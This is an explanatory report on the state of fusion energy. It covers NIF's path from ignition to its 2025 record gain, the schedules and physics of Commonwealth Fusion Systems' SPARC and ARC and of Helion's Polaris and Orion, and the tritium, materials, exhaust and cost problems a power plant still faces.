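Near ignition, a small improvement in the implosion can increase the yield many times over. At 5 keV the fusion rate grows roughly as temperature to the power of 3.4, so a hot spot that is 10 per cent hotter gets 38 per cent more heating from helium, while its radiation losses rise by only about 5 per cent. The extra heating raises the temperature, which speeds up fusion again.

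This feedback has very little time to work, because the hot spot cools as it expands and does work on the fuel around it. If self-heating is slightly too slow, expansion stops it early and the yield is modest. If it is slightly faster, the temperature rises faster and faster before the capsule flies apart, and the burn spreads into the cold fuel.

Researchers judge how close a shot came to ignition by estimating how well the implosion would have performed without self-heating. One index combines the number of neutrons with the fraction that lose energy on the way out, which indicates how dense the fuel was. A value of 1 marks ignition. The published measurements give about 0.6 for the February 2021 shot and about 1 for the August shot. By this measure, the implosion improved by less than a factor of two, but the yield rose eightfold.

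The changes behind this were also small, and the laser energy was almost the same in both shots. Narrowing the hohlraum's entrance holes from 3.65 to 3.1 millimetres let fewer X-rays escape, and the team used the saved energy to keep the laser at full power for longer. The new capsule also had far fewer pits and voids.

On a chart of energy released, the yield therefore looks flat for a decade and then rises steeply. The best result up to 2018, about 50 kilojoules, was 20 times the 2012 yield but only 0.6 per cent of the 2025 record.

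Extrapolating NIF's yield would have given a poor forecast even on a logarithmic scale. The yield doubled between about 2014 and 2017. At that pace, NIF would have needed almost 16 more years to reach breakeven, until around 2033, but it took only five. For tokamaks after 1995, extrapolation would have been far too optimistic.

Before ignition, NIF passed three other milestones while its scientific gain was still below 0.1. Fusion energy matched the energy in the fuel by about 2014 and exceeded the energy of the imploding shell by 2017, and self-heating exceeded heating from compression in early 2021. These milestones showed progress in the physics, but not how long the remaining problems would take to fix.

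### December 2022: breakeven

To make the design less sensitive to flaws, the team thickened the capsule by about 7 per cent and used 8 per cent more laser energy. A thicker capsule holds the fuel together for longer and keeps more contaminating material out of the hot spot, but it takes more energy to drive. The team worried that raising the peak power would damage the optics, so they lengthened the pulse instead. They could do this only because engineers had added new shields to protect the optics from debris.

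The first test, in September 2022, compressed the fuel unevenly and released 1.2 megajoules. In simulations adjusted to match that result, an even implosion released at least 2.5 times as much, or about 3 megajoules. A more even implosion on 5 December released 3.15 megajoules, according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), though the laser drew about 300 megajoules of electricity.

The higher yield came from burning more of the fuel. In an igniting capsule, the fraction burned scales with the fuel's density times its thickness, and with temperature to a power of about 1.8. Density times thickness was 1.15 times its August 2021 value, and temperature was 1.35 times as high. Together, these increases should multiply the fraction burned by about 2 (1.15 × 1.35¹·⁸). The measured fraction rose slightly more, from 1.8 to 4.3 per cent.

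The team had also successfully forecast the yield before the shot. A statistical model, trained on earlier NIF results and combined with detailed simulations, gave an average expected yield of about 2.5 megajoules. Abu-Shawareb's 2024 paper describes the shot as the first at NIF with a significant predicted chance of breakeven. The 2022 forecasters had a much easier task than NIF's original designers, because they were predicting the effect of modest changes to a design that had already ignited.

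Luck still played a part. The December capsule had 70 surface pits, down from 269 on the August 2021 capsule, but it contained more than 400 specks of tungsten-rich material, up from 15. In July 2023 the team repeated the shot with a better capsule and got 3.88 megajoules. Another repeat that September only just broke even.

### Better capsules and the record of 2025

By late May 2025, eight NIF shots had exceeded a gain of 1. Three of them used 2.2 megajoules of laser energy and produced between 3.4 and 5.2 megajoules of fusion energy. The record shot used slightly less laser energy and a better capsule.

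The diamond contains a little tungsten, which blocks energetic X-rays that would heat the fuel too soon. In earlier capsules the tungsten formed a layer with sharp edges. *Demonstration of mix mitigation and record performance using continuous dopant targets* explains that the wall's X-ray absorption changes abruptly at these edges, so its density also changes abruptly there during the implosion, which makes the boundary prone to mixing. In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually over 6 micrometres.

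The first shot with this design, in February 2025, released 5.0 megajoules, about 30 per cent more than the July 2023 shot. The second, on 7 April, released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reports that the new design yielded up to 2.2 times as much energy as the nearest comparable older shot, and that the hot spot reached 20.1 keV.

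Gradual doping can't account for all of this improvement, because both 2025 shots used it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the difference between them to a higher-quality capsule and better laser delivery. The design can yield either 5.0 or 8.6 megajoules, both well above breakeven, so it is still very sensitive to small imperfections.

The fuel would release about 74 megajoules if all of it fused, so the record shot burned almost 12 per cent of it. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues put the practical limit for this kind of fusion at a few tens of per cent, because the capsule always flies apart before all the fuel has burned.

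Researchers have since used ignition as a tool in other experiments. In June 2025 a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory cut windows in the hohlraum to let X-rays out, and the capsule still released 2.4 megajoules. On 1 October a 3.6-megajoule shot exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to neutrons to test whether warheads could survive a nearby nuclear explosion. With these two, at least ten shots have exceeded breakeven. But Vincent Tang, who heads Lawrence Livermore's laser directorate, told users in February 2026 that ignition shots "are never going to be easy" (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*).

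### Damaged optics and the planned upgrade

NIF has since temporarily lowered its maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules because debris was damaging the final optics, its director reported in February 2026 in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026). He blamed delays in refurbishment funding. Workers were halfway through repairing the 32 worst-affected beamlines, and he planned to return to 2.05 megajoules between July and September 2026. A decision on returning to 2.2 megajoules was to follow in the 2027 fiscal year, and repairs to the other 160 beamlines would take several more years.

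The limit matters because 1.9 megajoules is about how much laser energy NIF used in August 2021, when it fell short of breakeven. Better capsules have made up some of the difference, and one shot in October 2023 produced 2.4 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy.

A larger upgrade would add laser glass to empty slots in the amplifiers and raise the laser's maximum energy to 2.6 megajoules. The NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, approved the conceptual design in April and described the project's purpose as modernising the weapons stockpile (NNSA, 2026). Brunton expects the upgraded laser to start operating in 2032 if funding arrives on time, and to produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy.

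That forecast again relies on small improvements having large effects, since NNSA expects 20 per cent more laser energy to quadruple the yield. It is more credible than the forecasts before 2012, because the upgraded laser would have only 25 per cent more energy than the record shot, whereas NIF had 45 times the energy of Nova. Nuclear News' *New measurement of diamond phase change could mean increased ICF energy gain* (2026) reports that a better understanding of how diamond melts under pressure could triple the gain if researchers can control the other sources of loss.

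A yield of 30 megajoules would give a gain of about 12, almost three times the record gain set in 2025. Livermore considers yields of around 100 megajoules impossible with NIF's present laser power and energy. Brunton's plans include a successor in the 2040s with yields above 200 megajoules, but do not yet specify its laser energy.

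## SPARC, ARC and Helion: private companies' dates for power plants

More than 50 private companies work on fusion, and most expect it to supply electricity by the 2030s. Two American companies have named customers as well as dates. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) plans to open a plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. CFS is building a tokamak, the kind of machine with the best record in magnetic fusion, and is relying on stronger magnets to make it small. Helion's design is much less tested, and the company has published far less about how well it works.

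### Why CFS chose stronger magnets

CFS's first machine, SPARC, is a compact tokamak under construction in Devens, Massachusetts. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) traces the company's approach to an earlier compact machine at MIT.

The plasma pressure a tokamak can hold grows as the square of the magnetic field, and fusion power grows as the square of that pressure. Doubling the field therefore allows sixteen times as much fusion power from each cubic metre.

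SPARC's maximum magnetic field is 12.2 tesla, compared with ITER's 5.3. If plasma pressure were the same fraction of magnetic pressure in both machines, each cubic metre of SPARC's plasma would produce about 28 times as much fusion power as ITER's. A machine with SPARC's field could then match ITER's output with a plasma about a third as large in each dimension.

The stronger field also makes a high gain easier to reach. SPARC's plasma could have 5.3 times ITER's pressure, so it would need less than a fifth of ITER's confinement time for the same triple product, or about 0.7 seconds instead of 3.7. JET's record plasma of 1997 had a confinement time of 0.5 or 0.9 seconds, depending on the method of calculation. SPARC has to reach a similar time with a smaller plasma, and the prediction that it can do so relies on the same kind of scaling laws as ITER's.

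Compact, high-field machines have drawbacks. The forces on their magnets grow as the square of the field, and a machine that matched ITER's power would have only about a ninth of ITER's wall area to absorb the heat and neutrons.

Ordinary superconductors stop working in such strong fields. CFS winds its magnets from tape made of a "high-temperature" superconductor, which still has to be very cold but tolerates much stronger fields. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company's chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, says early reviewers doubted only whether CFS could build these magnets. A large prototype worked in 2021, and investors then put in $1.8 billion. By August 2026 CFS had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets, with nearly identical results. The magnets are now a much smaller risk than the plasma, which nobody can test until SPARC runs.

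### SPARC's progress and ARC's schedule

CFS designed SPARC for a gain above 10, but its first major goal is a gain of 1, or breakeven. That takes only about a quarter of the triple product needed for the design gain, roughly what JET reached in 1997. Shankland says CFS could either run the magnets at full strength with the plasma in L-mode or use a weaker field and rely on the better confinement of H-mode. Having both options makes breakeven less dependent on any one prediction about confinement.

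SPARC is behind CFS's original schedule. In July 2026, CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was about 80 per cent complete but gave no new completion date, according to POWER Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. In October, Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión* reported the company aimed to switch it on within the next year. Volný's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* gives 2027 as the date for demonstrating a gain above 1.

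The power plant, ARC, would supply 400 megawatts to the grid from a site in Chesterfield County, Virginia. Google and the Italian energy company Eni, both investors in CFS, have agreed to buy more than half of the plant's electricity. CFS applied in April 2026 to connect ARC to PJM, the largest US wholesale electricity market, and in July it was still seeking permits. It has ordered more than 10,000 kilometres of superconducting tape from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura.

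In June 2026 CFS published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Proctor 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). CFS says the papers "confirm the key physics" behind a plant that would run continuously. Outside physicists can now check the company's assumptions and calculations. But ARC's performance is still a prediction, and SPARC will be the first direct test of a plasma at such high field strength and power.

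Volný reports that CFS wants to start building ARC in 2027, immediately after good results from SPARC, and to supply electricity by the mid-2030s. The 1976 American plan allowed six or seven years for each new machine, from the first design funding to operation. CFS has already done much of ARC's design, so its schedule is not obviously impossible, but it leaves little time to redesign ARC if SPARC's plasma behaves unexpectedly.

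### How Helion plans to make electricity

Helion's machines work in pulses. Magnets form a ring of plasma at each end of a long chamber and fire the two rings at each other. Each ring is a field-reversed configuration, in which currents in the plasma create a closed magnetic field that helps hold the plasma together. The rings merge in the middle, and stronger magnets compress and heat the merged plasma until it fuses.

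*Helion получила $175 млн на полупроводники* (2026) describes how Helion plans to recover energy without a steam turbine. Fusion heats the plasma, which expands and pushes against the magnetic field. The changing field drives a current through the coils and recharges the capacitors that powered the pulse. Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, is 19 metres long and has capacitors that store over 50 megajoules, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*.

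Recovering more of the energy in each pulse could be a great advantage, since it lowers the gain needed to break even. Lawson's pulsed reactor needed a gain above 2 because it turned only a third of its energy back into useful form. A machine that recovers a fraction η of the energy in each pulse breaks even at a gain of 1/η − 1, which is only 0.11 for 90 per cent recovery.

The disadvantage is that the machine becomes very sensitive to losses. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, says that power electronics lose 5 to 10 per cent of the electricity passing through them, and that halving this loss could double a machine's output, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment*. Suppose a pulse uses 100 megajoules, fusion adds 18, and the electronics lose 10 per cent of the total. The machine recovers 106 megajoules, a surplus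 of 6. Cutting the loss to 5 per cent raises the surplus to 12. The surplus in this example doubles, as Kirtley says, but only because it is so small compared with the energy going in and out, and an extra loss of 6 per cent anywhere else would eliminate it.

Helion plans to use deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium, because their reaction produces only charged particles, which push on the magnetic field. In D-T fusion, neutrons carry four fifths of the energy and leave without pushing on the field. Helion's fuel still releases some neutrons, because some deuterium nuclei fuse with each other, and it needs a considerably hotter plasma than D-T does.

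### What Polaris has shown

In February, Helion (2026) announced that Polaris had become the first privately developed machine to produce measurable D-T fusion and had reached 150 million degrees, or about 13 keV. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan, reviewed some of the data and said he saw evidence of both. Publicly funded machines had done both by 1995. JET first used tritium in 1991, and the nuclei in TFTR's record plasma of 1995 were at 43 keV.

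Hua (2026) reports in *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion* that the first D-T pulse produced a neutron signal about ten times as strong as comparable pulses with deuterium alone. Diamond detectors picked up neutrons at 14.1 MeV, the energy expected from D-T fusion, and a plastic film recorded the tracks of helium nuclei.

This is good evidence that deuterium and tritium fused in Polaris, but weaker evidence that the fusion was thermonuclear. A few accelerated nuclei could also produce neutrons of about 14 MeV, and Polaris works by colliding two plasmas at high speed. Hua describes five kinds of detector but does not report comparing neutron energies in different directions, the test that revealed the mistake on ZETA. Helion does have a separate temperature measurement, whereas ZETA's team had no reliable one.

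The results also don't show how close Polaris is to producing useful energy. Helion was still working out the total fusion yield in February. Its announcement gave neither the plasma's density nor its energy confinement time, so outsiders can't calculate a triple product. Hua writes that the company still has to increase fusion "by orders of magnitude".

Two academic papers from 2026 argue that it will struggle to do so. According to Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, the French physicist Timothée Nicolas found that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", but also described himself as pessimistic about every fusion company.

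The German physicist Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons. Electrons do not fuse, but they take up part of the pressure the magnets can hold, and hot electrons radiate energy as X-rays. If collisions bring the two temperatures together, the plasma produces less fusion and loses more energy.

Helion replies that it can recover electricity much more efficiently than past estimates, and that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool. Both claims can be tested. Measuring the fusion energy and the recovered electricity from the same pulses would do more to settle the argument than another temperature record.

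### How Helion's dates have changed

Helion originally expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity as early as 2024. Polaris began operating only at the end of that year, and by September 2026 Helion had changed the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". A machine could meet the new goal while using far more electricity than it made. Helion says it dropped the old term because the industry had not defined it well. That complaint is fair of fusion terminology in general, but Helion could have defined the term itself instead of choosing an easier goal.

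Helion has also become vaguer about the date for Orion, its first power plant. It signed its contract with Microsoft in 2023 and began work on the site in Malaga, Washington, in July 2025. That summer it still promised to start supplying electricity in 2028, and it said on its website that the plant would produce at least 50 megawatts after an initial ramp-up. On its website, Helion now says only that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028".

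Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, has said that Orion will not reach 50 megawatts in 2028, and Neuhauser reports that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. Siebens says the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and begin operating by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that includes supplying electricity, so Helion might be able to meet the contract without supplying any. UA.News reported in October that the company was still aiming to supply Microsoft by 2028.

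Despite these changes and the uncertainty over the Microsoft date, Helion raised another $35 million in September, according to Stiffler (2026) in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*. The Commerce Department has since offered up to $175 million for research on better power electronics, but Kirtley says the results will come too late for Orion.

### Other companies and governments

The Canadian company General Fusion compresses plasma with a metal wall over thousandths of a second. American News Group's *The Unconventional Route to Fusion Power Just Hit a World First*, a promotional article, reports that General Fusion's LM26 machine heated electrons to about 1.1 keV in 2026. The UK Atomic Energy Authority helped measure the temperature by Thomson scattering, which makes the result more credible. But a British team used the same method to measure about the same temperature in the T-3 tokamak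 in 1969. LM26's next goal is 10 keV, where D-T fuel fuses thousands of times more readily than at 1.1 keV.

Pacific Fusion, an American company, plans to crush fuel with very large pulses of current, as Sandia's MagLIF experiment does. By 2030, it aims to release more fusion energy than its whole system stores for each pulse. The company's *Clarity and transparency on the path to fusion energy* estimates that a power plant would need to release three or four times that much.

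| Project | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Gain above 1 | 2027 |
| Orion | Initial operations | 2028 |
| Orion | Full power of 50 megawatts | 2029–30 at the earliest |
| Pacific Fusion | More fusion energy than the system stores | 2030 |
| ARC | 400 megawatts to the grid | Early 2030s |
| Two European pilot facilities | Testing technology for power plants | Early 2030s |
| Chinese programme | Industrial prototype | 2035 |

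The European dates come from the EU's first fusion plan, described in Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană pregătește terenul pentru accelerarea dezvoltării energiei prin fuziune*. One facility would use magnetic confinement and the other inertial confinement, and member states would have to pay for both. China is spending much more; POWER Magazine estimates its public and government-directed investment in fusion at $6.5 billion to $13 billion.

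The International Atomic Energy Agency's *World Fusion Outlook 2026* finds that plans for fusion plants are starting to become industrial programmes. Petronotícias' *Agência Internacional de Energia Atômica vê avanços na fusão nuclear* reports that the agency puts the investment challenge at $80 billion.

### Are the early dates credible?

The companies have some advantages over earlier programmes. CFS has magnets that ITER's designers did not have, and a company can change a design or replace a supplier without negotiating with seven governments. Investors can also release money when machines pass technical tests, as they did after CFS's magnet test in 2021.

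Money is less of a constraint than it was. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports on a survey of 56 companies by their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association, which found that the industry raised almost $4.5 billion in a year. That is roughly $1 billion in 1978 dollars, about the highest yearly budget on the 1976 plan's aggressive path. But that plan concentrated its money on a few large tokamaks, while today's investors fund many competing designs.

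World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* reports that 71 per cent of companies in the same survey expected a fusion plant to supply the grid by the 2030s. Their forecast is weak evidence about when a plant will arrive, because the companies depend on investors who want to hear an early date. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) notes that a company without a clear route to revenue struggles to raise money. Neuhauser attributes Helion's valuation of $15.5 billion to its promise to be years ahead of its competitors.

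Pacific Fusion proposes judging companies by the milestones they have demonstrated in peer-reviewed experiments. This standard is sensible, although Pacific Fusion has an interest in it because it has published several papers. By late 2026 no private company had reported a scientific gain of 1. CFS can at least cite decades of published tokamak results close to breakeven, while Helion is asking investors to trust measurements that few outsiders have seen.

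Even if SPARC succeeds, a commercial power plant would still be a long way off. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within ten years, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, which would put the first commercial reactor near the middle of the century.

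## From energy gain to electricity: what a power plant still needs

NIF has passed scientific breakeven, and ITER's designers expect a gain of 10. If engineers connected either machine to a turbine, it would still use more electricity than it generated. A power plant also has to make its own tritium, survive years of neutron bombardment, get rid of its exhaust heat, run for most of the year and sell its electricity at a price customers will pay. Researchers have far less experimental evidence on these requirements than on gain.

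### The electricity balance of an ITER-like plant

Suppose a plant ran continuously at ITER's target of 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Assume again that it turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity and that 70 per cent of the electricity used for heating reaches the plasma. The 40 per cent figure already allows for some extra heat from breeding tritium in lithium.

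| | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Heat from fusion and plasma heating | 550 |
| Electricity generated | 220 |
| Electricity used for plasma heating | −71 |
| Left for everything else | 149 |
| ITER's other electricity use | About −300 |
| Balance | About −150 |

The hypothetical plant in the opening section sent 149 megawatts to the grid, but a real plant would need some of that electricity to pump coolant, maintain a vacuum and keep its magnets cold. World Nuclear News estimates that ITER will use roughly 300 megawatts, though ITER is an experiment and does not have to earn money by selling electricity. A power plant's designers would try to use much less, but they would have to halve that figure just to keep the hypothetical plant from using more electricity than it produced.

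Raising the gain would not solve this problem. If the plasma ignited and needed no heating, the plant would have 200 megawatts left for everything else, only 51 more than at a gain of 10. Building a bigger plant would help more. At a gain of 10, each megawatt of fusion power leaves about 0.3 megawatts of electricity after heating, so about 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would supply the 300 megawatts that the plant's other systems need, provided that their demand did not grow with the plant.

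Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that the scientific gain times the heating efficiency should be at least 10. Heating then uses about a quarter of the electricity generated. They conservatively expect magnetic machines to heat their plasma with an efficiency above 50 per cent, so they require a gain of about 20. ITER's target gives a product of only 7. But the rule assumes an ordinary steam turbine, so a machine that recovered energy as efficiently as Helion hopes to could work with a much lower gain.

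### NIF with a better laser

*National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (Thomas, 2022) reports that NIF's laser draws about 300 megajoules of electricity per shot. The best shot released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light. If a plant captured the combined 10.7 megajoules as heat and converted 40 per cent of it to electricity, it would get back 4.3 megajoules, or 1.4 per cent of what the laser used.

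Much of the shortfall comes from the laser, which turns only 0.7 per cent of its electricity into light on the target. A laser with 15 per cent efficiency would need 13.9 megajoules of electricity for the same shot, and the plant would still lose 9.6 megajoules per shot.

A plant breaks even on electricity when the gain plus one equals 1 divided by the product of the two efficiencies. With efficiencies of 15 and 40 per cent, that is 1/(0.15 × 0.4), or 16.7, so the gain has to be about 16.

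| Laser efficiency | Gain to break even on electricity | Gain to send the grid three times what the laser uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent (NIF) | 360 | About 1,400 |
| 10 per cent | 24 | 99 |
| 15 per cent | 16 | 66 |

Wurzel and Hsu's required gain of about 100 for laser fusion corresponds to the laser that is 10 per cent efficient. NIF's record gain of 4.1 is a quarter of what a plant with a 15 per cent efficient laser needs to break even and a sixteenth of what it needs for a comfortable surplus. The gain of about 12 expected from NIF's planned upgrade would still be too low for that plant to break even. These estimates exclude the electricity needed to cool the plant and make its targets.

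### Breeding tritium

A D-T plant burns about 56 kilograms of tritium for each gigawatt-year of fusion power. *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025), a proposal to make gold in fusion plants, compares this with the roughly 130 grams a year per gigawatt that heavy-water fission reactors produce as a by-product. At that rate, fueling one gigawatt of fusion would take more than 400 gigawatts of heavy-water reactors. Tritium also has a half-life of about 12 years, so nobody can stockpile it indefinitely.

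The plant therefore has to rely on its lithium blanket for tritium. Each fusion reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make one new tritium nucleus by striking lithium-6. Some neutrons inevitably hit steel or escape through openings in the blanket. To make up for these losses, designers add a material such as beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast neutron hits them.

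The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium nuclei bred for each one burned. *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024) explains that the ratio has to exceed 1 by some margin because a plant loses tritium through decay and absorption in its materials, has to keep a reserve, and may also have to supply the first fuel for other plants.

The breeding margin a plant needs depends heavily on how much of its fuel burns before the pumps remove it. According to *Tritium-Lean Fusion Power Plants with Asymmetric Deuterium-Tritium Transport and Pumping* (2024), about 98 per cent of the tritium is recycled when burning is inefficient. For every gram burned, the plant has to recover 49 grams from the exhaust. Losing a thousandth of that tritium would raise the required breeding ratio from 1 to about 1.05. JET's vessel retained a far larger fraction in 1997, though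 a modern machine would not have the carbon films that probably trapped much of it. Laser fusion has an advantage because it can burn more of its fuel, almost 12 per cent in NIF's record shot.

Designers think they can achieve the necessary ratio. *MANTA* (2024), a study of a tokamak pilot plant, calculates that its design could sustain itself with a ratio of 1.02, and assumes 1.10 in its fuel simulations. The difference is small enough for errors in the model to matter. The study also acknowledges that nobody has developed or tested a complete tritium fuel cycle.

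Critics doubt the calculations. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) calls a self-sustaining tritium cycle "absolutely impossible". That is too strong, because the nuclear reactions allow a ratio above 1. The dispute is about how many neutrons a real blanket would lose. Fusion's supporters have serious doubts too. *Stellarators as a Fast Path to Fusion* (2021) quotes a review of tokamaks which concluded that present physics and technology "will not enable" power plants to meet their requirements for tritium supply and safety. The paper argues that stellarators would do better, partly because they do not need current-drive equipment, which takes up space in the blanket.

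Experimenters have so far tested tritium breeding only on a small scale, in projects such as BABY, described in *Advancing Tritium Self-Sufficiency in Fusion Power Plants* (2024). ITER is due to test sections of breeding blanket but will get its tritium from outside sources. The 3 × 10²⁵ neutrons planned for its first phase of D-T operation correspond to about 150 grams of burned tritium, roughly what a plant with a gigawatt of fusion power burns in a day. The first full test of self-sufficiency will therefore probably be in a pilot plant that already needs to breed its own tritium to keep running.

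### Neutron damage and the life of the wall

Neutrons from D-T fusion carry 14.1 MeV, while the forces between atoms in a solid correspond to energies of 10 to 100 electronvolts. A single neutron can therefore knock many atoms out of place. Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, note that neutrons travel about 10 centimetres between collisions, so they cause damage throughout a component. The neutrons also turn some nuclei into other elements and produce helium, which does not dissolve in solids and builds up inside them.

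Whyte and colleagues treat the wall as able to withstand a fixed amount of fusion energy per square metre before the operators have to replace it. If X is that limit, P the fusion power per square metre and t the time needed to replace the wall, the wall lasts X/P and the plant runs for a share of the time equal to

1 / (1 + tP/X).

Assume, purely for illustration, a limit of 10 megawatt-years per square metre and a replacement time of one year.

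| Fusion power per m² of wall | Wall life | Share of time running | Average power per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 MW | 4 years | 80% | 2.0 MW |
| 5 MW | 2 years | 67% | 3.3 MW |
| 10 MW | 1 year | 50% | 5.0 MW |

Quadrupling the fusion power raises the average by a factor of only 2.5, because the plant spends more time shut down. The average can never exceed X/t, or 10 megawatts per square metre in this example, however powerful the plasma is. Beyond a certain point, a plant benefits more from a tougher wall or faster repairs than from more fusion power.

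Nobody knows X for a real D-T wall. Europa Press' *Comienzan en Escúzar (Granada) las obras del edificio* explains that existing data come from irradiation with fission neutrons, which does not fully cover the energies and conditions in a fusion plant. ITER will add little, because the neutrons planned for its whole lifetime, spread over a plasma surface of about 700 square metres, correspond to about 0.4 megawatt-years per square metre, a twenty-fifth of the limit assumed here.

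IFMIF-DONES, an accelerator under construction at Escúzar in southern Spain, will fill this gap by exposing wall materials to intense neutron radiation. Its partners are Spain, Croatia, Italy, Japan and the European Union. Europa Press's *El Ayuntamiento de Escúzar (Granada) concede licencia de obras* reports that the main building should be ready for its final components at the end of 2029.

Even if DONES stays on schedule, its results will come too late to guide the design of plants that companies want to open in the early 2030s. Operators of those plants will probably have to replace the walls often and learn from the used ones. That is a workable way to develop a technology, but it makes early operating costs very hard to predict.

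### Exhaust heat

Neutrons spread their energy through the blanket, but the remaining heat leaves through the edge of the plasma. In ITER this will be 150 megawatts, 100 from helium nuclei and 50 from external heating. Some of it radiates evenly onto the walls. The rest follows magnetic field lines to the divertor, where it lands on narrow strips. If 100 megawatts landed on two strips, each 5 centimetres wide and running right round the ring, every square metre would receive about 26 megawatts, or about 40 per cent of the power leaving a square metre of the Sun's surface.

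The exhaust also wears the surface away. Whyte and colleagues write that ions strike it with an energy about five times the local plasma temperature, while dislodging an atom takes only 1 to 5 electronvolts. Operators can cool the exhaust by adding a gas such as neon, which radiates the heat over a larger area before it reaches the divertor. If they add too much, the gas gets into the centre of the plasma and weakens the fusion.

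JET ran with a tungsten divertor and produced fusion for several seconds at a time. ITER will test its divertor with much more heat in 400-second pulses, but a plant running 80 per cent of the time would operate for 25 million seconds a year. SPARC should provide data before ITER does, from a compact machine where the same power has to leave through a smaller area.

Tokamaks also have to avoid disruptions. *Stellarators as a Fast Path to Fusion* calls protecting ITER from them "extremely challenging" and says a power plant would have to eliminate them almost entirely. A bad disruption can force a shutdown for repairs, which an experiment can tolerate but which would cost a power plant income every day.

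### Maintenance and cost

After D-T operation, the inside of the vessel is too radioactive for people to work in, so remotely operated machines have to replace the wall and divertor. JET's engineers have used such machines to replace components, but a power plant would need them to replace most of the inner wall within months. ITER's assembly team took 5.3 months to prepare and install a single vessel module, even without radiation to keep people away.

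Whyte and colleagues combine these factors into an economic gain, which is a plant's income divided by its costs. A viable plant needs a value of at least 1, but reaching 1 doesn't guarantee viability because the model leaves out some costs. For the wall in the first row of the table, suppose that 30 per cent of the fusion energy reaches customers as electricity and sells for $50 per megawatt-hour after running costs. Each square metre then earns about $1.3 million before it needs replacing. That money has to pay for the new wall and for that square metre's share of the magnets, buildings, staff and interest.

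Estimates of those costs are still rough, especially for laser plants. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) identifies the laser as the dominant cost of these plants, and its working group is collecting benchmarks so that estimates rely less on "coarse historical scalings".

Only long operation can show whether a fusion plant is reliable. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) proposes running a demonstration plant for 5 to 10 years before industry judges whether commercial plants could last more than 25 years. By comparison, ITER's first deuterium-tritium phase is equivalent to 47 hours at full power.

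### Ten laser shots a second

A laser fusion plant has to repeat its best shot continuously. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) calculates that a gigawatt of fusion power takes ten shots a second at 100 megajoules each, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Inertial Fusion Energy* gives the same rate. At that rate, a plant would use 864,000 targets a day. NIF has taken years to record at least ten shots above breakeven. When it first reached breakeven, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, was still asking whether it could fire such shots more than once a day.

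The targets also have to be very cheap. With a 15 per cent efficient laser and a gain of 66, a 100-megajoule shot sends about 8.5 kilowatt-hours to the grid. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity is worth 42 cents, so each target can cost only a few cents if the plant is to cover its other expenses. Larger yields would allow more expensive targets, and Budil says calculations suggest that hundreds of megajoules are possible.

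Cheap targets would still have to be very good, because NIF's yield varies greatly with capsule quality. A plant would have to mass-produce capsules at least as good as NIF's best, or use a design that tolerates more flaws.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Basic Research Needs Workshop on Inertial Fusion Energy* rated how ready each part of a laser fusion plant was, on a scale from 1 (only basic principles are known) to 9 (a proven system).

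| | Indirect drive (NIF's method) | Direct drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition and reactor-level gain | 4 | 3 |
| Laser energy, efficiency and firing rate | 4 | 4 |
| Mass production of targets | 2 | 2 |
| Injecting and tracking targets | 2 | 2 |
| Chamber and first wall | 1 | 1 |

The workshop took place in 2022, and its panel called the ratings preliminary. NIF's gain has since risen, but NIF cannot test the items in the lower rows of the table. Its planned upgrade will increase the energy of each shot but not the firing rate. Debris from its shots already damages its optics, and a power plant's chamber would have only a tenth of a second to clear before the next target arrived.

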